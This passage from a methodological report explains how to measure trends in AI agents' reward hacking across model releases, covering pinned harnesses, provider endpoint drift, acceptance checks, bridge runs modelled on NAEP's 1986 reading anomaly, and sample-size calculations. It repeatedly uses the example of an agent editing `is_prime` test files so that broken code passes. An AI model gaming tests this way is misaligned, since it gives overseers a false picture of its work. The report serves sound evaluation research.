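| Scoring code | Commit `7c1e`, uses the agent's copy of the tests | Open | Commit hash |
| Hack judge | `judge-a`, prompt 3; a person checks flagged runs | Detects | Saved weights, prompt and threshold |

A lock file lists the exact version of every software package, including those that other packages depend on. A schema formally describes the inputs that a tool accepts. The model receives the schema along with the tool's name and description, so the record must include the full text of all three.

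The prompt entry should hold everything the model received, because instructions from separate layers can conflict in ways that aren't visible in any one layer. Kapoor and colleagues found that the benchmark AssistantBench told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the harness told them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which counted as a wrong answer.

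Evaluators need to record how each limit is defined as well as its value. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, which documents the records kept by the evaluation software Inspect, a token limit can count all tokens or only the model's output. Inspect can also limit either clock time or a measure of time that leaves out most waiting, such as delays caused by a provider's rate limits. Under a clock-time limit, an agent has less time to find an exploit when the provider is busy.

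Some harnesses have no setting for a limit that a tester wants to pin. Vats and Golev capped two of their harnesses at 40 turns but could not cap OpenCode, which reached 40 turns or more in about 12% of its runs with one model and 29% with the other. Testers who cannot pin a turn limit can still log the number of turns.

A minor harness update can also open or close an exploit. One recent change to Inspect, listed by UK AISI, makes it enforce user permissions when reading and writing files in the sandbox. If a tester had made `test_primes.py` read-only for the agent, an editing tool that ignored user permissions could still have changed it. After the update, the same edit would fail. Another listed change stops agent commands from bypassing the run's recording, which could affect how many hacks a judge detects.

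### Settings that a tester cannot pin

| Control | Fields |
|---|---|
| The tester can pin | Harness, tool definitions, image, permissions, network rules, the tester's own prompts, most limits, attempts, scoring code, stored open-weight models |
| The tester can only log | Thinking tokens used, provider speed, refusals and reported fallbacks, live web pages that agents opened |
| Out of reach | Weights behind a provider's endpoint, prompts and filters that the provider does not disclose, retired models |

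An endpoint is the address to which a tester sends requests for a model. Together AI, a company that hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer version, R1-0528, on the day that version came out, without changing the endpoint's name. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, results from before and after the switch appear to come from the same model but are not comparable. Recording the test date would let a reader notice the problem but would not restore access to the older version.

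The weights can differ even between two calls on the same day. Kapoor and colleagues found that by default OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, could send one call to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy. The 4-bit copy stores the weights less precisely and may behave differently. Vats and Golev used OpenRouter's default routing and warn that repeating their experiment exactly would require pinning the provider and the sampling settings in effect at the time.

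A saved request contains everything the harness sent, but not any instructions the provider added afterwards. If the provider changes those instructions without announcing it, the hack rate can change even though every field in the tester's record stays the same.

### Open-weight models as fixed points

A tester can download an open-weight model, store its files with their hashes, and run it years later on the same machines with the same software. Suppose such a model edits the `is_prime` tests in 20% of runs in 2026 and 35% in 2027. With 100 runs at each date, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model is the same, so some other part of the test setup has probably changed, and the tester should find out which part before attributing a similar rise to a newer model.

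The fixed model has to hack at a moderate rate, because one that never finds the exploit will stay at 0% even if the exploit becomes somewhat easier or harder to find. The tester also needs about 290 runs at each date for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hacking rate from 20% to 30%.

A steady reward hacking rate in the stored model is only partial reassurance, because a change in harness, tools or settings could affect another model's rate without affecting the stored model's. The stored model also doesn't run on the provider's servers, so rerunning it can't reveal a new filter or hidden prompt there.

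Open weights are useful for the judge as well. GLM-5.2, which labelled the runs in BAITBENCH, is an open-weight model, so a later tester could apply the same judge to new runs. If the full records of old runs are kept, the tester could also relabel those with a new judge, which makes the judge the easiest part of the setup to change for runs that have already finished.

### Why a frozen setup still ages

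An unchanged image can behave differently if it depends on anything outside itself. *EnvPilot* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software projects, criticises an earlier benchmark because its tasks aren't tied to specific commits, so its results drift as the projects change. Its own benchmark, AES-Bench, ties every task to one commit. This fixes the project's code but not the websites where an agent might download packages or look up a solution.

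Recording network responses can solve part of this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends logging them so that a tester can replay a run exactly. But a new model may request a page that no earlier model opened. The tester then has to return an error, which may block an exploit, or fetch the page from the live web, which may introduce one. For coding tasks, a stored collection of packages with no other network access is easier to keep constant.

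Even if an evaluator keeps a complete copy of the environment, newer models may have been trained on the tasks, their published solutions or known exploits. The evaluator can record when the tasks and solutions became public, but usually can't establish what a model learned from them.

Old harnesses can also stop working with new models. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed the `stop` option that many harnesses relied on, and developers had to change their code before testing either model. LiteLLM, a library that connects harnesses to different providers, identified OpenAI's reasoning models by their o-series names, so it didn't support reasoning in GPT-5 until its developers updated it.

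Failures like these bias a trend if the harness doesn't report them. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that hit a provider's rate limit, failed silently and were marked wrong. As with refusals, counting such runs as clean would make the new model look better behaved.

Kapoor and colleagues see no perfect way to maintain an old harness. Updating its libraries can subtly change how agents behave, while patching the old versions creates more and more work. For measuring a trend in reward hacking, patching the old versions is usually better, with a new version label and a list of exactly what changed. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft wing design, follows a similar policy. A rebuilt runtime gets its own fingerprint and protocol revision, and results from different versions of the evaluator stay separate. Corrections to the documentation don't count as changes to the evaluator.

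### Acceptance checks before each new model

A few simple checks before the full test can catch many of these problems. The tester can first compare the first request sent to the new model with the one sent to the previous model. Any difference in the prompts, tool definitions or effort setting, apart from the model's name, needs an explanation. This comparison would catch a forgotten `AGENTS.md` file or a harness that sends each model its own instructions.

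Next, the tester can measure how often tool calls work. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Schema Compliance Rate", the share of model outputs that the harness can read without repairing them. The rate for earlier models in the same harness is a better standard than requiring every call to succeed, which would be unrealistic. In Kapoor and colleagues' log analysis of the science-coding benchmark SciCode, 98% of failed tasks and all successful ones included at least one tool-use failure.

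Suppose older models sent unreadable calls 1% of the time and the new one sends them 8% of the time. Over 50 turns, the new model would lose about four turns to formatting errors, leaving fewer for both honest work and exploits. Running a few tasks in the model's native harness can help find the cause. If the errors disappear there, the old tool format is probably the cause. If they remain, the model may be worse at using tools, and the tester should not correct for that.

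A control task with a known solution checks the rest of the system. In Harbor, a framework for running agents in sandboxes, each task comes with instructions, an environment, tests and a solution. For `is_prime`, the stored solution should pass the tests and the broken function should fail them. The new model should then try an easy repair several times in the same harness. If it fails at a repair that much weaker models could make, the tester should read the run records before starting the full test.

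Broken tasks are common enough to justify this check. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's format and had people review the hardest tasks. The reviewers rejected about a third of them as broken. In all four tasks they reviewed from the GAIA2 benchmark, the software never triggered the events the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out. A task that no honest solution can pass resembles those in ImpossibleBench, and a model's hack rate on it isn't comparable with its rate on a working version.

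The tester should also run the scripted exploit checks described earlier, both for exploits that should work and for those that should fail. The list of known exploits will never be complete, and Shi and colleagues warn that stronger agents may exploit tasks that no current agent can.

Finally, the tester should read some full records from a small trial. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before they analyzed the logs and found that the official harness was showing agents examples from the test. They discarded all the results from that harness. A trial of a few runs per model might have exposed the leak much sooner.

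### What existing systems record

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard already has much of the infrastructure needed to measure a trend. It can run each task in its own container or virtual machine, keeps the agent's code separate from the benchmark's, and records every model call with its settings. Running hundreds of machines at once cut evaluations from weeks to hours, which makes it practical to test old and new models in the same week. Its main weakness for measuring hack rates is that most results come from a single run of each task because of the cost, so they have no estimate of the random error.

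Zhang and colleagues' Harness Card would help a reader notice that two setups differ, but would not always give enough detail to rebuild one. Their short example describes the tools as "Task-relevant tools; minimal schema; structured errors", which could fit many sets of tools. A longer table adds details such as which errors lead the harness to retry a tool call. Zhang and colleagues also ran the models in the providers' default configurations, so a later tester who did the same could get different settings. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, recommends reporting random seeds, numbers of trials and hardware as well.

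Inspect comes closest to filling in the `is_prime` record automatically. Its log has fields for the model's settings, package versions, limits, scoring methods and any fallback to another model. It can also record the commit of the evaluation code and whether the tester had uncommitted changes, which the commit alone would not show. If someone changes a limit during the test, the log keeps both the original value and the change.

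The sandbox entry in an Inspect log gives a type and an optional configuration file, so the tester may have to add the image's hash. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default saves the raw requests for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. Saving all of them requires an extra option. When a reviewer corrects a score using Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value and can include the reviewer's name and reason, which is useful if people overrule the judge.

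Inspect can resume an interrupted test and reuse the finished runs. If the tester has edited the task file in the meantime, one set of results could contain runs from two versions of the task. Starting the test over takes more compute but avoids this.

Neither the Harness Card nor Inspect's log has a dedicated field for known exploits. A study of hacking trends needs one that records the result and date of each exploit check. Without it, a reader may have every setting and still not know whether an agent could have edited the tests successfully.

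### What it costs to publish the record

Saving prompts, hashes and configuration files costs very little, but repeating the tests can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 comparing eight models across 54 benchmarks. A smaller set of tasks is much cheaper to repeat. One pass through the 82 tasks that Shi and colleagues selected cost between $4 and $293, depending on the model and harness.

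Publishing full run records creates a different problem, because a record of a successful hack shows how to repeat it. Later models could learn the exploit in training or find it through a web search, as agents have already done with published benchmark answers.

Withholding everything would prevent outsiders from checking the trend. A reasonable compromise is to publish the settings, prompts, tool definitions and harness code, but keep the exploit scripts and the most revealing run records private. The tester can publish hashes of the private files at the start and give the files to an independent reviewer, who can later confirm that nobody altered them. Once the tester retires the tasks, the private files can become public.

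There is little reason to hide the `is_prime` exploit, since editing a test file is a well-known trick. A newly discovered flaw in a scoring program is more sensitive. Even a line in the settings such as "uses the agent's copy of the tests" could reveal it, so the tester may have to withhold that entry too and publish only a hash of the entry combined with a long random string, so that nobody can guess the contents.

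## How can a trend continue when part of the setup has to change?

Even a pinned setup has to change eventually, for example when the harness stops working with new models. Bridge runs can separate the effect of that change from the effect of a new model, but only while the older models and the old setup are both still available.

### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In 1986, reading scores fell so sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds that NAEP officials did not believe the results. Scores among 13-year-olds rose slightly. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the officials asked test publishers and state testing offices whether they had seen a similar decline, and they had not.

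NAEP had changed its procedures since the previous reading test in 1984. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly. They could not rule out the changes to the test or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an outside panel also blamed the changes, pointing out that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked more background questions. One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought instead that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics might have contributed to it.

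To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 tests to samples of students in 1988, and Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), they concluded that the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. A slight decline remained at all three ages, which they could not fully explain. Their advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP left 1986 out of its trend.

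NAEP changed the measure again in 2004, but this time it tested the old and new formats side by side. It randomly assigned students to one format or the other, according to its *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*. In reading, about 14,000 students took the old version and 24,000 took the new one. NAEP published both averages, which for 9-year-olds were 219 on the old version and 216 on the new one.

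Only the new version included students who received accommodations for a disability or limited English, and they account for most of that 3-point difference. The difference is little evidence about the format itself, because NAEP had adjusted the scores to match among the other students before comparing the averages.

It was more useful to check whether the new format affected some groups more than others. In reading, NAEP found a measurable difference for only one group, 9-year-old boys, and decided that the trend could continue. For a hacking trend, the equivalent check is whether the new setup affects some models more than others.

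### Making a bridge run

A tester has an advantage over NAEP because the same model can take both versions of a test without remembering the first. The tester runs several older models on the same tasks in the old and new setups within a few days, keeping everything else the same, including the judge. As with system card figures, last year's published rate can't replace a fresh run.

In this invented example, a tester has to replace a harness after testing three models. Each rate comes from 1,000 independent runs.

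| Model | Old harness | New harness | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 20% | +6 |
| B | 16% | 30% | +14 |
| C | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| D (newest) | Not run | 30% | Unknown |

Subtracting the mean shift of +7 points from D's rate gives 23%, which suggests that D hacks slightly more than C. But if D responds to the new harness as B did, its rate in the old harness would be 16%, lower than C's. If it responds as C did, the rate would be 29%. The average correction therefore can't show whether hacking rose or fell from C to D in the old harness.

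With 1,000 runs per rate, chance is very unlikely to explain such different shifts. With only 200 runs per rate, shifts at least this uneven would appear about 8% of the time even if the harness affected all three models equally.

More runs would not make the average a much better estimate of D, because the shift differs between models. If shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth model's shift, based on these three, is −26 to +40 points. Ten models with the same mean and spread would narrow it to −9 to +23 points.

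The tester should therefore publish both values for A, B and C and draw a separate line for each harness. In the old harness, hacking rises with every model. In the new one, it rises from A to B, falls at C and rises again at D. If the old harness can still run D, the tester could measure D there instead of guessing.

If the three shifts had been +6, +8 and +7, a single correction would have been defensible, though it would still have been a guess for D. It is best to set the rule for joining the two series before seeing any results.

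### How many runs a bridge needs

At a hack rate of 20%, 200 independent runs leave a standard error of 2.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each setup. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 runs per setup, so bridging three models would take more than 6,500.

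Using the same tasks in both setups can reduce this number, because some tasks are easy to hack in both setups and others in neither. Suppose a model hacks 17% of tasks in both setups, 3% only in the old one and 8% only in the new one. The rates are still 20% and 25%, but the noise comes only from the 11% of tasks where the results differ. About 340 tasks, with one run in each setup, would be enough. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed if a task's result in one setup doesn't help predict its result in the other. Comparisons between models benefit in the same way. METR (2026) notes that its error bars for these comparisons are a bit smaller because models' results are correlated.

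Repeating the same tasks adds less information than running new ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. Suppose a tester reaches 1,090 runs by giving a model 109 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs on the same task is 0.5. The effective number of independent runs is

1,090 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 198

The standard error is then 2.8 points, not the 1.2 that the usual formula gives for 1,090 runs. The repeats give a better estimate for those tasks, but not for other tasks of the same kind. With only five tasks, a new harness that opens an exploit on one of them could raise the hack rate by 20 points, and the tester would have little idea whether the harness opens such an exploit on one task in five or one in fifty. The analysis should therefore treat tasks, not runs, as the independent units.

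A shift that is not statistically significant may still be too large to ignore. Before joining two series, the tester could require the 95% confidence interval for each model's shift to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. For a model with a 20% hack rate and no true shift, about 1,350 independent runs in each setup would give an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

### METR's change of framework

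METR changed its tasks when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect, so it compared the two systems using only the old tasks, with five models. The table gives each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, in human working time.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
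| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The average change is −4%, but the individual changes range from −35% to +34%. Some of that spread is noise. For example, the interval for Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect extends from 71 to 437 minutes.

The results also show the value of comparing scores task by task, which is how METR found its two significant differences, for GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o's intervals overlap heavily, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes in Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 in Inspect. Those intervals allow for a different draw of tasks, which does not matter when both systems use the same ones.

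METR then ran three of the models on the new tasks in both systems and found only minor differences. The o3 horizon, which had fallen by 17% on the old tasks, rose from 116 to 119 minutes. A comparison of two systems on one set of tasks may therefore not apply to another set, though chance could explain some of the discrepancy.

Between the old and new versions of METR's estimates, the time horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise.

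The longer trend's doubling time is about 196 days in both versions. However, METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and used their old estimates in the new trend, which it calls "stitched". If these models' horizons would also have fallen on the new tasks, the new trend should be steeper. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides both versions, with the raw data and analysis code. A tester of reward hacking would need a separate comparison of hack rates under the old and new setups.

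### Four designs

The costs in this table assume six successive models and 300 runs for each combination of model and setup. The overlap design changes the setup once, after the third model, and both grids use four setups.

| Design | Combinations | Runs | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything frozen | 6 | 1,800 | Differences between models in one setup | Behaviour in any newer setup |
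| Overlap at the change | 9 | 2,700 | Effect of the change on the three older models | Effect of the change on later models |
| Full grid | 24 | 7,200 | Every model's rate in every setup, including interactions | Behaviour outside the four setups |
| Rotating grid | 12 | 3,600 | Average effects of models and setups, if interactions are small | Most individual interactions |

The simplest design is to keep everything fixed, and NAEP adopted it after the 1986 problem. NCES's *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005) records that students received identical reading booklets in seven assessments from 1984 to 1999, none of them in 1986. NAEP also had a separate main test, which could change with the curriculum.

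Even identical questions can become easier. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, cites a science question about acid rain that students probably found easier once the news had covered the subject. A frozen hacking test has the same weakness if its exploits become well known. A small frozen series is still worth keeping alongside a more current one, as NAEP did, because a disagreement between them would alert the tester to a problem.

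An overlap takes more work, but it measures how the change affected particular models. Applying that result to later models assumes that the change affects them in the same way. Kolen notes that linking two NAEP tests relies on a similar assumption, that an effect measured in one year also holds in others. The only way to check this is to repeat the study, which a tester could do by running one or two newer models in the old setup for as long as it works.

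A full grid, in which every model runs in every setup, avoids that assumption for the combinations it includes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang and colleagues cite Harness-Bench, which ran eight models in six harnesses. They also found that switching among the four harnesses supplied with TAU-bench moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extending the grid becomes expensive because each new setup requires rerunning every earlier model.

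In a rotating grid, each model runs in only some of the setups. With six models and four setups, for example, the first model could run in setups 1 and 2, the next in 2 and 3, and so on, returning to setup 1 after setup 4. These 12 combinations are enough to estimate a baseline, five differences between models and three between setups. That leaves three spare measurements for checking whether the model and setup effects simply add. If they don't, the tester needs to test more of the combinations.

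The setups must also share enough models. Hardy and colleagues warn that statistical assumptions can produce estimates for poorly connected parts of a grid but cannot replace the missing evidence. Their data on USACO, a programming benchmark, cover 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 combinations, so one model ran in both. Any estimate of the harness effect from the USACO data alone depends on that model.

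For most testers, an overlap with three or more models is a reasonable minimum. The rotating grid is a better choice when the setup changes with nearly every release, since it doesn't require a separate bridge each time.

### When an old model has been retired

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. It ran o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before their providers withdrew them. Testers can do the same when a provider announces a retirement date, even if the new setup is only partly ready.

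If the model is no longer available, the remaining older models can serve as anchors, meaning models with results in both setups, but their shifts may differ from the missing model's. If B had been retired in the invented example, the tester would have seen shifts of only +6 and +1 and would not have known about B's 14-point shift.

A tester can sometimes use old run records to bound the effect of a setup change. Suppose a retired model hacked successfully in 20% of its runs, and in 6% of all runs its only exploit was editing the tests. The new sandbox makes the tests read-only and changes nothing else. The old model's rate there would have been between 14% and 20%, depending on how often it would have found another exploit. Ignoring random error, a new model that hacks in 10% of runs has improved by between 4 and 10 points. If it hacked in 17% of runs, it could be either better or worse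 than the old model.

The effect of a change that opens an exploit is also limited by the share of tasks it affects. If the exploit becomes available on 15 of 100 equally weighted tasks and nothing changes on the others, the hack rate can rise by at most 15 percentage points.

Changes to the analysis are easier to handle because they require no new runs. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier models' fell by less, so no single correction factor would have worked for all of them. A tester who has kept the raw results can instead recalculate every model's figure, including those of retired models.

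If neither anchors nor bounds are good enough, the tester should mark a break by ending one line, starting another and calculating no slope across the gap. Marking the change is useful even when a bridge exists. In NCES's *Trends in Academic Progress*, the mathematics chart labels the original and revised formats separately and gives two scores for 2004, such as 241 and 239 for 9-year-olds. NAEP had judged that this trend could continue, but the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets its policy, later said the 2004 changes had disrupted the trend lines. Because the chart shows both scores, readers can decide whether to join them.
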